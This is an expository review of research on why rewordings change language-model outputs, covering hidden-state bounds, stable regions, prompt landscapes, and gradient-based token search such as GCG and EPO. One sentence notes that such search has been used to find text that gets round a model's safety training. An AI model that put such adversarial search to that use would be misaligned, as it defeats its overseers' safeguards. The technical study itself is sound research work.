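Better scoring removes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts, but some rewordings still change a model's answers. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) look for the cause in the model's hidden states. They find that the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning move further apart from layer to layer, and they derive a limit on how much the output can differ as a result.

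### A bound from slope and distance

Liu and Chu measure the output by the natural logarithm of the probability of a target token, usually the letter of the correct option. This is the loss on that token with the sign reversed. Suppose two wordings lead to hidden states h₀ and h₁ after some layer, and let Δh be the difference between them. If g is the gradient of the log probability at h₀, the first-order estimate is

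change in log probability ≈ g · Δh

This is the same sum of slopes times changes as for the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the length of g times the length of Δh, so

|change| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

In an invented example, a hidden state has only two entries and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has a length of 0.5. Three different displacements of length 5 then share the same bound:

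| Δh | Estimated change | Bound | Effect on the target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12 times as high |
| (3, 4) | −0.7 | 2.5 | halved |
| (4, 3) | 0 | 2.5 | none |

They calculated the bound for 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion weights. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and put each question into 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between wordings grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose, as it did in the other models.

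For contrast, Liu and Chu trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ten classes of small photographs. The distance between images of the same class fell through the first three of the network's four stages and rose in the last. They conclude that language models lack this clustering and must therefore learn each wording separately, with no guarantee of learning them all equally well.

They also compared the bound with an existing measure of sensitivity, the average difference in correctness between two templates for the same question. Within each family, models with a higher bound also had higher sensitivity. But each family has only two or three models, so this is weak evidence.

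### Which edits move the hidden state most

When one prompt stays fixed, so does its gradient, and the bound then depends only on how far an edit moves the hidden state. Liu and Chu tried seven kinds of edit:

- Typing errors in one to three words usually moved it further than stray spaces, capitals or punctuation marks did, and these moved it further than synonyms. A synonym, unlike a typing error, leaves most of the prompt's tokens as they were.
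- Moving the instruction about how to answer from the end of the prompt to the start had more effect than shifting a few tokens by a place.
- In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, replacing a word in the second half of the template had more effect than replacing one in the first half. In the 4-billion-weight Qwen model it was the other way round. GPT-2 and Pythia showed no such trend with size.

The paper's main text reports that shifting token positions is worse than replacing tokens, but its appendix reports the opposite for every model.

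### Does distance explain the sensitivity?

A high bound allows a large change but doesn't make one likely, because the change also depends on the angle between Δh and the gradient, which Liu and Chu do not measure. In a hidden state with 3,000 entries, a random displacement typically has a cosine of about 0.015 with the gradient. With a bound of 2.5, the estimated change would then be only 0.04. Rewording doesn't move the hidden state at random, so the real figure could be much higher, but we can't tell from the bound alone.

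Liu and Chu also measured distances differently for the image classifier. They first scaled its hidden states to a length of 1, so that only direction counted. They evidently did not do this for the language models, since the distances they report exceed 2, the maximum between two states of length 1. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) cites earlier work finding that hidden states get longer with depth. If two states grow from a length of 1 to 100 while the angle between them narrows from 60° to 40°, the distance between them grows from 1 to 68, but the measure used for the classifier would show them moving closer together.

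The hidden state's growing length does less to explain why the bound rises. Later layers normalise the state before using it, so a state ten times as long has a gradient roughly a tenth the size, and the product of gradient and distance stays about the same. The rise is also odd because the difference in log probability between two given prompts is the same whichever layer the bound comes from. If the bound held at every layer, the tightest limit would be the lowest bound, which comes from the early layers, where the distance is close to zero.

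The likely explanation is that the calculation leaves out most of the prompt. Liu and Chu's formulas use a single hidden state, apparently the one at the last position. In Llama, two prompts that both end in "Answer:" have the same embedding at that position, so the distance and the bound are both zero before the first layer. The prompts can still produce different outputs, because attention brings information from all the earlier positions into the last one.

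Their own test of causation points the same way. They ran one wording, replaced its hidden state partway through with the one from another wording, and let the remaining layers finish. This sets the distance at that layer to zero. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log probability between the two runs was:

| Hidden state replaced | Difference in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
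|---|---|---|
| not replaced | 2.49 | 12 |
| a quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Replacing the hidden state reduced the difference in all 11 models, and more so in later layers. This shows that the state carries much of the difference between the prompts. Liu and Chu also take it as confirmation that distance causes sensitivity, but replacing a hidden state copies everything in it, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of distance. A distance of zero should also have brought the difference to zero, but in the last row one wording still makes the answer about twice as probable as the other. The remaining difference presumably comes from the earlier positions.

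Some of this sensitivity may be correct behaviour. Four of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and three with a request to reply A, B, C or D, but the other five end with the text of the last option. A letter is a natural next token after "Answer:" but much less so after the text of an option. A model that predicts text well should therefore give the letter different probabilities, even though a person would read the templates as the same question. This may be why, in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the output scores than the question did. The earlier objection to log-likelihood scoring applies here too.

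### Stable regions and their boundaries

The bound also relies on the first-order estimate, which holds only for short steps. Liu and Chu justify the estimate by arguing that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that the distance between them reaches 70. Other experiments suggest that the output changes very non-linearly with the hidden state.

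In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last position's hidden state after the first layer for pairs of prompts. They then moved from one hidden state to the other in 50 steps, ran the remaining layers from each step and measured how far the final hidden state had moved. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the scores of the two likely next words, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve.

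They call the flat stretches stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became steeper with more training and in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 7 billion weights. In untrained models, the output changed at an almost constant rate. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The output also changed at a nearly constant rate for prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues infer that both prompts lie in one region. But the curves show only relative change, so a straight line could represent a large or tiny total change. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because better models distinguish even similar prompts more precisely.

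Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found boundaries of this kind in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They rotated hidden states without changing their length and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. The output changed slowly around hidden states from real text, but quickly at a barrier between two such states. Artificial hidden states with similar overall statistics usually shared one region, with no barrier between them. In one chat model, pushing the hidden state at a single token across a boundary into the region associated with refusal made the model refuse a harmless request.

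*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that how soon a change leaves its region depends on its direction. The paper compares directions that each represent a concept, such as the average difference between sentences with "he" and with "she", with mixtures of two such directions. In six models, including Gemma-2-9B, the output responded sooner along the pure directions than along the mixtures. The effect is modest. By the paper's fitted formula, an even mixture of the gender and wealth directions in Gemma has to go about 6% further than it would if only the size of the change mattered. Random directions showed no such difference.

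The same model can have stable regions and also increase the distance between some hidden states. Suppose a hidden state is a single number x, and every layer replaces it with 1.5x − 0.5x³. Each layer moves positive numbers below 1 up towards 1 and negative numbers above −1 down towards −1, so the boundary between the two regions is at 0. The table follows two pairs of numbers, with the same starting distance within each pair.

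| Layers | Distance between 0.8 and 1.0 | Distance between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 4 | less than 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 8 | less than 0.001 | 2.00 |

A small disturbance fades if it stays within a region, but if it crosses a boundary, it grows until the disturbed and original states are as far apart as the two regions. This fits the measurements of rounding errors, which hardly grew from layer to layer. Replacing a token is a much larger change, so it is more likely to cross a boundary.

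The example also shows that Liu and Chu's bound can be too low as well as too high. Slopes are least informative about a nearby boundary when the output is almost flat. After eight layers, the output at a starting point of 0.1 has nearly levelled off at 1, so its slope there is only about 0.18. For a step of 0.2 down to −0.1, this gives a bound of 0.035, but the true change is 2.00.

None of these experiments tested whether two wordings of the same question tend to lie in the same region. Janiak and colleagues changed only the last token, and Finlayson and colleagues took tokens at random from unrelated documents. The idea that harmful rewordings cross a boundary is still a guess.

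### How rugged is the landscape of whole prompts?

People who improve a prompt by changing a word at a time assume that similar prompts get similar scores. Autocorrelation tests this assumption. One takes all pairs of prompts that lie a distance d apart and computes the correlation between the scores of the two members:

ρ(d) = correlation of score(p) and score(p′) over all pairs with distance(p, p′) = d

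In a smooth landscape, the correlation between prompts' scores is high at short distances and falls gradually, while in a rugged one it is low even between close neighbours. Noise in the scores also lowers the correlation. If half the variance is noise, scores from two tests of the same prompts will correlate at only 0.5.

Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, applied this to a task in which Llama 3.2 checked whether a statement contained an error. A separate model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, and the distance between two prompts was 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. Hintze built two sets of prompts. Prompts in the systematic set all used the same sentence, which told the model to check a statement and pay attention to certain kinds of error; only the kinds listed varied, covering every combination of ten. The diverse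 set came from a program that repeatedly reworded a prompt and favoured versions unlike those it already had.

| | Systematic set | Diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | clustered around 50% | from near 0% to over 60% |
| Distance between prompts | 0.002 to 0.385 | 0.102 to 1.225 |
| Correlation as distance grows | falls smoothly | low, then highest near 0.3, then falls |

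The same task looked smooth or rugged depending on which prompts Hintze sampled, much as the apparent shape of the weight landscape depends on the direction of the slice. In the diverse set, nearly all ten kinds of error showed the peak near 0.3.

Hintze then simulated a person adjusting a prompt. He started 100 random walks from each of the 50 worst prompts in a set, moving to other prompts in the set within a maximum step size, and recorded the best score on each walk. In the systematic set, steps of up to 0.063 were enough to raise the score from 45.8% to 61%. In the diverse set, short steps left the score at about 8.6%, and it rose to 54% only when steps of 0.4 to 0.5 were allowed. Hintze concludes that small edits get stuck in a rugged landscape and that larger jumps work better.

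Part of this result follows from how the sets were made. No two prompts in the diverse set are less than 0.102 apart, so a walk limited to shorter steps can't move, and one allowed slightly longer steps has few neighbours to choose from. A person could try the many wordings in between, but the experiment doesn't show how those would score.

Noise is a problem for the systematic set. Its prompts cluster around 50%, about what a model would score by guessing whether each statement contains an error. The test had 100 pairs of correct and incorrect statements. If a model guessed on all 200, its score would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 1,024 such scores would typically range from about 39% to 61%. The actual scores range from about 40% to 65%. Each walk keeps the best of many noisy scores, so some of the improvement on the walks may be luck. The smooth fall in correlation suggests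 that the differences are not all noise, but judging by the scale of Hintze's plot, the correlation never gets much above 0.15, so even in this smooth landscape a prompt's score does very little to predict its neighbour's.

Llama 3.2 also graded the answers. It was given the correct answer for comparison, which should reduce grading errors, but it could still misgrade replies in an unusual form. Hintze cautions that other models and tasks may give different landscapes. The prompts in the systematic set also don't all mean the same thing, because they ask the model to look for different errors.

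### Searching for prompts that survive rewording

If some prompts sit on narrow peaks, an automatic search that looks only at accuracy may choose one of them. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, describe a search called TARE that scores a prompt by its worst paraphrase instead. They define the textual sharpness-aware loss of a prompt p as

L_S(p, ρ) = the largest L(p′) among all prompts p′ within distance ρ of p

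where L is the average loss on a set of examples. The idea comes from a method of training weights that minimises the loss at the worst nearby point. For text, a language model decides what counts as near, by judging whether the meaning is the same.

Suppose one prompt has an error rate of 10% and its paraphrases have rates of 12%, 15% and 35%, while a second prompt has a rate of 14% and its paraphrases have rates of 15%, 16% and 18%. An ordinary search compares 10% with 14% and selects the first prompt, but TARE compares the worst paraphrases, 35% and 18%, and selects the second.

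Each round of the search has three steps:

1. A language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, and TARE finds the one that does worst on three training examples.
2. A language model sees the current prompt, this worst paraphrase and a critique of its failures, and proposes an improved prompt.
3. TARE writes three paraphrases of each candidate and keeps the candidate whose worst paraphrase does better. It accepts the change only if the new worst paraphrase also beats the old one on separate validation questions.

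A variant called ATARE first sorts the parts of a prompt into constraints (such as the output format), method and style. It then rewords the constraints cautiously and the style freely, because changes to the constraints tend to do the most damage.

Wan and colleagues tested both on five models, including GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, and used either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and improve the prompts. For each task, the table gives the mean of the ten published gains in accuracy over TextGrad, an earlier method that revises a prompt in response to written criticism.

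| Task | Test questions | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 100 | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Working out when someone was free | 100 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Tracking swapped objects | 100 | 4.1 points | 6.7 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,319 | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |

The largest single gain was 14 points, for ATARE with Llama 3 8B on tracking swapped objects. Neither method ever did worse than TextGrad. However, the gains were smallest on the only task with a large test set, and on a 100-question test, a 3-point gain is three more correct answers.

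These figures measure the accuracy of the final prompt as written. They show that the search finds better prompts, but not that those prompts lose less accuracy when reworded. Wan and colleagues conclude that TARE also narrows the accuracy gap between a prompt and its worst paraphrase. To support that, they would need to report the accuracy of the worst paraphrase for both TARE and TextGrad, using paraphrases that neither search had seen. TARE also runs many more prompts per round than a search that tests one candidate at a time, so a fair comparison would give both the same number of model calls.

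Three paraphrases are a small sample for finding the worst one. If one paraphrase in ten fails badly, three chosen at random will include no bad ones 73% of the time. TARE's paraphrases are meant to expose weaknesses, which should improve the odds, and accuracy changed little when Wan and colleagues varied the number from one to eight. But the paraphrases only swap words and rearrange sentences, leaving out typing errors and changes of separator. A prompt could pass all of TARE's checks and still fail because of a misspelt word. In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, misspellings moved hidden states further than synonyms or stray punctuation did.

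## Searching for a string of tokens by gradient

TARE improves a prompt by having a language model reword it, so it tests only text that a language model would write. Anyone with access to a model's weights can search more widely by using the gradient of the loss to predict which tokens to replace. This is discrete token optimisation, a search for the string of tokens that best achieves a measurable goal.

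*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) used gradient search to find text that most strongly activates one internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder finds in the hidden states, like the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. One feature in layer 25 responds to words such as "bit" and "little", and another to text about magnets. Researchers usually interpret a feature from the passages that activate it most in a large collection of text. A search can find strings that are not in the collection, and can separate properties that always occur together there, such as a topic and a language.

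The height of this prompt landscape is the feature's activation at the last token with the sign reversed, so lower is better, as with a loss. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the number of ten-token strings is

256,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁵⁴

Testing all the possible strings at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10³⁷ years. About 2.56 million strings differ from a given one by a single token. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, the standard method ran for 50 steps on six strings at a time, with 32 trial swaps per string at each step, so it tested at most 9,600 strings per feature.

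### Estimating the effect of a swap

The search needs a slope, but there are no intermediate values between two tokens. The solution is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as looking the token up. The multiplication also works when the entries are fractions, so the loss has a slope along every entry, including those for tokens that aren't in the prompt.

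Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token a with token b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

ΔL ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. In an invented example with embeddings of only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0) and g is (0.5, −1):

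- a token at (0, 1) has an estimated change of −0.5 − 1 = −1.5
- a token at (2, 1) has an estimated change of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5
- a token at (1, −1) has an estimated change of 0 + 1 = 1

The first token looks best. One forward run of the model to compute the loss and one backward run to compute the gradient give g at every position. Some multiplication, which takes little compute, then gives an estimate for all 2.56 million swaps, whereas measuring them exactly would mean running the model 2.56 million times.

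Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at every position of the current string.
2. Estimate the effect of every swap and shortlist the most promising ones.
3. Run the model on swaps from the shortlist to find their exact loss.
4. Keep the best string and start again from there.

### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find small edits that made a news classifier mislabel articles. The classifier read text one character at a time. In an item about the township of Soweto, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the predicted category from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

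HotFlip combined edits using beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each stage. It kept ten, recomputed the gradient for each and extended them all. This made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong answer for more than 90% of the articles. Greedy search, which keeps only the best edit at each stage, was less effective.

Three years later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the estimate to prompts. It searched for a few tokens that, when added to every film review, would help a model judge whether the review was positive. For one position at a time, the program shortlisted 10 or 100 tokens, tested each on a separate batch of reviews and kept the best. With the resulting tokens, the model RoBERTa judged 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. For BERT, a smaller model, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%.

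Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, in 2023. It shortlists replacement tokens for each position in the string, then tests a random sample of these swaps. Cardoso and colleagues shortlisted 512 tokens per position, which gave 5,120 swaps at each step for a ten-token string, and they tested 32 of them. Researchers have also used this kind of search to find text that gets round a model's safety training.

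GCG does not take into account whether the text is readable. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extends it into evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO). EPO keeps a population of strings and scores each one on the activation it produces and the probability a language model assigns to it. Each slot in the population weights the two scores differently. With a population of one and no weight on readability, EPO is the same as GCG.

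### When the slope picks the wrong token

The estimate uses the slope at the current token, but a swap covers the whole distance to another token, and the slope can change on the way. Suppose a string has a loss of 2. Let t measure how far an embedding has moved from the current token, at t = 0, to the new one, at t = 1. Two possible swaps follow these invented curves:

- swap A: L = 2 − t + 1.5t²
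- swap B: L = 2 − 0.2t − 0.6t²

| t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Estimate at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss along swap A | 2.00 | 1.84 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| Loss along swap B | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 1.20 | 1.8 |

At the start, the slope is −1 for A and −0.2 for B. The estimate therefore predicts that A will lower the loss to 1.0 and B only to 1.8. But the loss curves upwards for A, reaching 2.5, and downwards for B, reaching 1.2.

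Exact tests of the shortlisted swaps only partly solve the problem. If the shortlist includes both swaps and the program tests them, it finds that B is better. If the shortlist has room only for A, the program finds that A is harmful but never tests B. A longer shortlist is less likely to omit good swaps, but it takes longer to test or leaves more of its entries untested.

### Swaps that only work together

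Even exact tests of every single swap can miss an improvement that requires two. Suppose a feature responds to a particular two-word phrase and the prompt contains neither word. Let a be 1 if the first word is in place and 0 if not, let b be the same for the second word, and suppose the loss is

L = 2 + 0.3a + 0.4b − 1.6ab

| | Second word absent | Second word present |
|---|---|---|
| First word absent | 2.0 | 2.4 |
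| First word present | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Either word alone raises the loss, but together they lower it to 1.1. A search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at 2.0, because the original string is a local minimum, meaning that no single-token change lowers the loss.

You can't find the pair from the gradient at the original string either, because a first-order estimate for two swaps is the sum of the two separate estimates, which here predicts a loss of 2.7. Testing every pair exactly isn't feasible, since ten positions and 256,000 tokens give about 3 trillion pairs. A beam search can find the pair if it keeps the string with a loss of 2.3 for another round. With the first word in place, the second changes the loss by 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, and the new gradient can point towards it.

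In EPO, as Thompson and colleagues describe it, each new population comes only from strings that have just had a token swapped. The search can therefore accept a small rise in loss if every swap it tested was harmful. This gives it some chance of crossing a low barrier, but only if it picks the right first word by luck.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts*, report a related effect in Flan-T5, an open model from Google. They put each token in the vocabulary in front of 16 examples of a reasoning task and measured how the loss changed. About 1% of the tokens lowered the loss considerably, while most had no effect or raised it. Restricting a search to the best 1% cuts the number of possible five-token prompts by a factor of 10 billion, and prompts drawn at random from this smaller set were much better than prompts drawn from the full vocabulary. But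 combining the tokens that worked best alone did not necessarily give the best prompt, so Zhou and colleagues still had to search over combinations.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) also argue that searches with single-token swaps get trapped in local minima, and that escaping may require several coordinated changes. They added larger jumps to EPO in two ways. In one version, a language model is periodically given the strings found so far and proposes new ones. In the other, the program keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and a second model rewrites the rest. Both versions balanced activation and readability better than EPO alone. However, the added models also write more fluent text, so the result doesn't establish that escaping local minima caused the gain.

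### How well gradients predicted real swaps

Cardoso and colleagues tested the swap estimate on 50 features chosen to cover a range of difficulty. For each feature, they took the recorded strings from GCG's best and worst runs and generated new swaps. Half the swaps used the 1,024 tokens ranked highest by the gradient, and half used tokens to which Gemma assigned a high probability at that position, chosen without the gradient. They then measured which swaps increased the activation.

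Among the top 1,024 tokens, successful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks. The largest improvements were more common near the top, though, so the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

Ranking tokens by gradient also missed many good swaps. Among the tokens to which Gemma assigned a high probability, some that gave improvements ranked near the bottom of the vocabulary by gradient. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. Any reasonable shortlist based on the gradient would have excluded them, as it did swap B.

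The estimate was still better than chance. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient ranks were more often improvements. The top 1,024 tokens make up only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a ranking can be informative overall and still be a poor guide to the order within that group. The gradient is better for roughly filtering tokens than for finding the single best one, which is why the exact tests matter so much.

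These results apply to features of one model. Some of them respond to a single token, and Cardoso and colleagues compare the search for such a token to looking for a needle in a haystack. The gradient at an unrelated token may contain almost no information about which token the feature responds to. The gradient could be more informative for a goal that improves gradually as more of the right words appear.

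### How much the starting string matters

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, starting from different random strings of 12 tokens. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated texts can raise the neuron's activation as high as 5, but above that it responds almost only to phrases like "for example". The worst run therefore missed what the neuron mainly responds to, and its result alone would give a wrong idea of the neuron's role.

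They report that EPO and GCG both get stuck often, so every 30 steps their program keeps only the string that scores best under a randomly chosen weighting of activation and readability, and rebuilds the population from it. The new strings are much worse at first, but after about ten steps they are typically better than those before the restart.

Such differences come from both the starting string and GCG's random choice of trial swaps. To separate the two, Cardoso and colleagues took the starting string with the best average result in their main test, which a model had written, and the one with the worst, which was made of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each on 50 features, most of them difficult.

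The model-written start gave the higher activation in 62% of comparisons. If each feature counts as one comparison, that is 31 out of 50, and chance alone would give at least 31 about 6% of the time. Runs from the same start also diverged, with final activations typically differing by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that GCG depends heavily on both the start and the path. The evidence for the path seems stronger, because the test of the start compared only two strings.

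Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a preference for readable text helps the search avoid local minima, many of which may be gibberish. They added a penalty for improbable text to GCG, at four strengths. Stronger penalties led to lower activations, so the penalty did not make the landscape easier to search. Hintze's experiment with reworded instructions also suggested that readable prompts can form a rugged landscape.

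### Beam search and separate groups

Beam search can also work without gradients. BEAST, which Cardoso and colleagues included in their comparison, starts with short strings and repeatedly adds next tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Their version kept the 128 best strings at each stage and tried 32 continuations of each. BEAST adds tokens only at the end, so it can't improve the earlier context.

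ADAPT, their own method, combines beam search with swaps:

- Three independent beam searches produce the starting strings. They can insert tokens in the middle as well as add them at the end.
- The main search improves ten strings over 25 steps. At each step, it picks at random between swaps that the gradient suggests and swaps that the model considers likely.
- The strings stay in three groups. Each group keeps its two best strings, even if another group has better ones, and the remaining places go to the swaps that bring the largest improvements.

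The groups keep the population from filling up with small variations on one string, so a search direction that looks poor early on can survive long enough to improve.

They compared the methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma. Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. Each cell in the table gives the share of features on which the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's method.

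| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

GCG was the best of the three older methods in the early layers, but BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. The two often failed on different features, which supports combining them. ADAPT roughly matched or beat every other method in all six layers.

The comparison doesn't show which part of ADAPT helped most, because Cardoso and colleagues didn't test the beam search, the mixed swaps and the groups separately. The result for EPO also needs some caution because, as they point out, EPO uses its six places for different balances of activation and readability, and these strings tend to become variations of one another. GCG had six independent attempts at the highest activation, and only its best one counted.

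### Soft prompts

Another approach avoids the discrete search by using a soft prompt, a list of embeddings that need not match any real tokens. Ordinary gradient descent can train it in steps as small as necessary while the model's weights stay fixed. Projection, or snapping, then turns the result into text by replacing each embedding with that of the nearest token.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the snapped text reveals about a soft prompt. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. They then trained them again with an extra penalty that pulled each prompt towards an irrelevant text:

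penalised loss = task loss + γ × distance from the text

The 62 texts included instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web and elsewhere. With γ at 0.01, the soft prompts snapped almost exactly to these texts and still solved the tasks:

| Task | Accuracy, free soft prompt | Accuracy, pulled towards irrelevant text | Overlap of snapped text with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
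| Film reviews, 5 ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| Topic of a news item | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt for rating films snapped to a line of computer code and still scored 50.5% on the five-rating task. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average whether the prompts were pulled towards a correct description of their task or towards irrelevant text. The drop was smaller in larger models. On the two-rating task, it was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. With only four tokens, however, the snapped text matched less than 60% of the intended text.

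*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites *Prompt Waywardness* for the claim that snapping makes a soft prompt much worse. The main results of *Prompt Waywardness* score the soft prompts, not the snapped text, but they make the claim very plausible. The same irrelevant text was close to good soft prompts for five different tasks, and a single text, such as a line of code, is unlikely to make the model perform all five.

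The informal experiment *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* shows the problem more directly. It gave ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in blanks, the sentence "The animal that says bark is a ____". Gradient descent then adjusted the embeddings until the prediction matched the one for the same sentence with "neigh" in place of "bark". After 500 steps, the embedding of "bark" had moved about 0.8, compared with a distance of about 2.5 from "bark" to "neigh". Even after 10,000 steps, its nearest token was still "bark".

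The embedding had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but the cosine between its movement and the direction of "neigh" was only about 0.3. Of the 0.8 it had moved, only about 0.24 was progress towards "neigh", a tenth of the way. When the experiment started from random embeddings instead of a real sentence, the loss again approached zero and none of the nearest tokens changed. Snapping each embedding to its nearest token would therefore give the same text after training as before it.

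With Llama-3.2-1B, the loss also fell close to zero after short movements from random starts, but the nearest tokens did change, to other meaningless ones. The post doesn't establish why. A random point may be almost equally far from many tokens, so a small movement could change which is nearest.

### Why a good soft prompt makes bad text

A soft prompt can move in the most useful direction, but a swap can only move towards another token. Suppose embeddings have 2,000 numbers and the directions from the current token to the other 256,000 are random. The cosine between such a direction and the most useful one is typically about 0.02, and only about 0.1 for the best of the 256,000. By the first-order estimate, even the best swap would have to be about ten times as long as a free movement to have the same effect. Real tokens aren't placed at random, so some swaps may do better, but moving freely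 still has a large advantage.

In swap A, gradient descent along the line between the two tokens stops at t = 1/3, where the loss reaches its minimum of 1.83. No text corresponds to that point, so it has to be snapped to a token. The nearest token is the original one, so snapping brings the loss back to 2.0. Choosing the other token would raise it to 2.5.

Khashabi and colleagues give a more general explanation. Each token is surrounded by a region of infinitely many points that are closer to it than to any other token. A deep network can respond very differently to points in the same region, so a soft prompt can make the model perform almost any task while staying within the regions of the tokens in an irrelevant text. Training can thus find the small but powerful changes to the input embeddings that Chen and colleagues had predicted. Other researchers found stable regions along straight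 lines between hidden states, but the findings are compatible because gradient descent searches for exceptional directions that such lines would rarely follow.

One possible remedy is to snap the prompt after every training step instead of only at the end, but then it may never move. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the embedding starts at 0 and moves 0.1 toward 1 at each step. Snapping returns it to 0 every time. Wen and colleagues avoid this by keeping a soft copy of the prompt. At each step, they compute the gradient for the snapped text but apply the change to the soft copy. After six steps the copy is at 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so the text changes.

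In one test, the method searched for eight tokens that matched a picture according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. An image generator then drew a new picture from those tokens. On one set of pictures, the similarity between the original and the new picture averaged 0.697, compared with 0.408 for soft prompts of the same length. The soft prompts scored well with CLIP, but much of that success did not carry over to the image generator, even though it processed text with the same component as CLIP.

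The soft copy prevents the search from stalling but doesn't correct a misleading slope. With swap A, the slope at the original token would push the copy towards the new token, where the loss is 2.5. The slope there is 2 in the opposite direction, so the next step would push the copy back, and the search could alternate between the two tokens without trying swap B.

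## Unreadable strings that work like ordinary prompts

Gradient search can also find strings that people can't read but that make a model respond much as it does to an ordinary prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) call such a string an "evil twin" of the original prompt. One evil twin of "Give 5 examples of common family values" is "letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily".

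### How alike are two prompts?

Melamed and colleagues compare two prompts by the replies that each one makes likely. Let P*(d) be the probability of a reply d after the original prompt, and P(d) its probability after another prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL = Σ P*(d) × ln(P*(d) / P(d))

where the sum runs over all possible replies. It is zero only if the two prompts give every reply the same probability. Suppose a model can only answer yes or no, and says yes 80% of the time after the original prompt:

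| Other prompt | Yes | No | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 0.03 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 0.83 |
| D | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.88 |

Prompt D usually gives the right answer, but it does slightly worse than C because it almost never gives a reply that the original gives one time in five.

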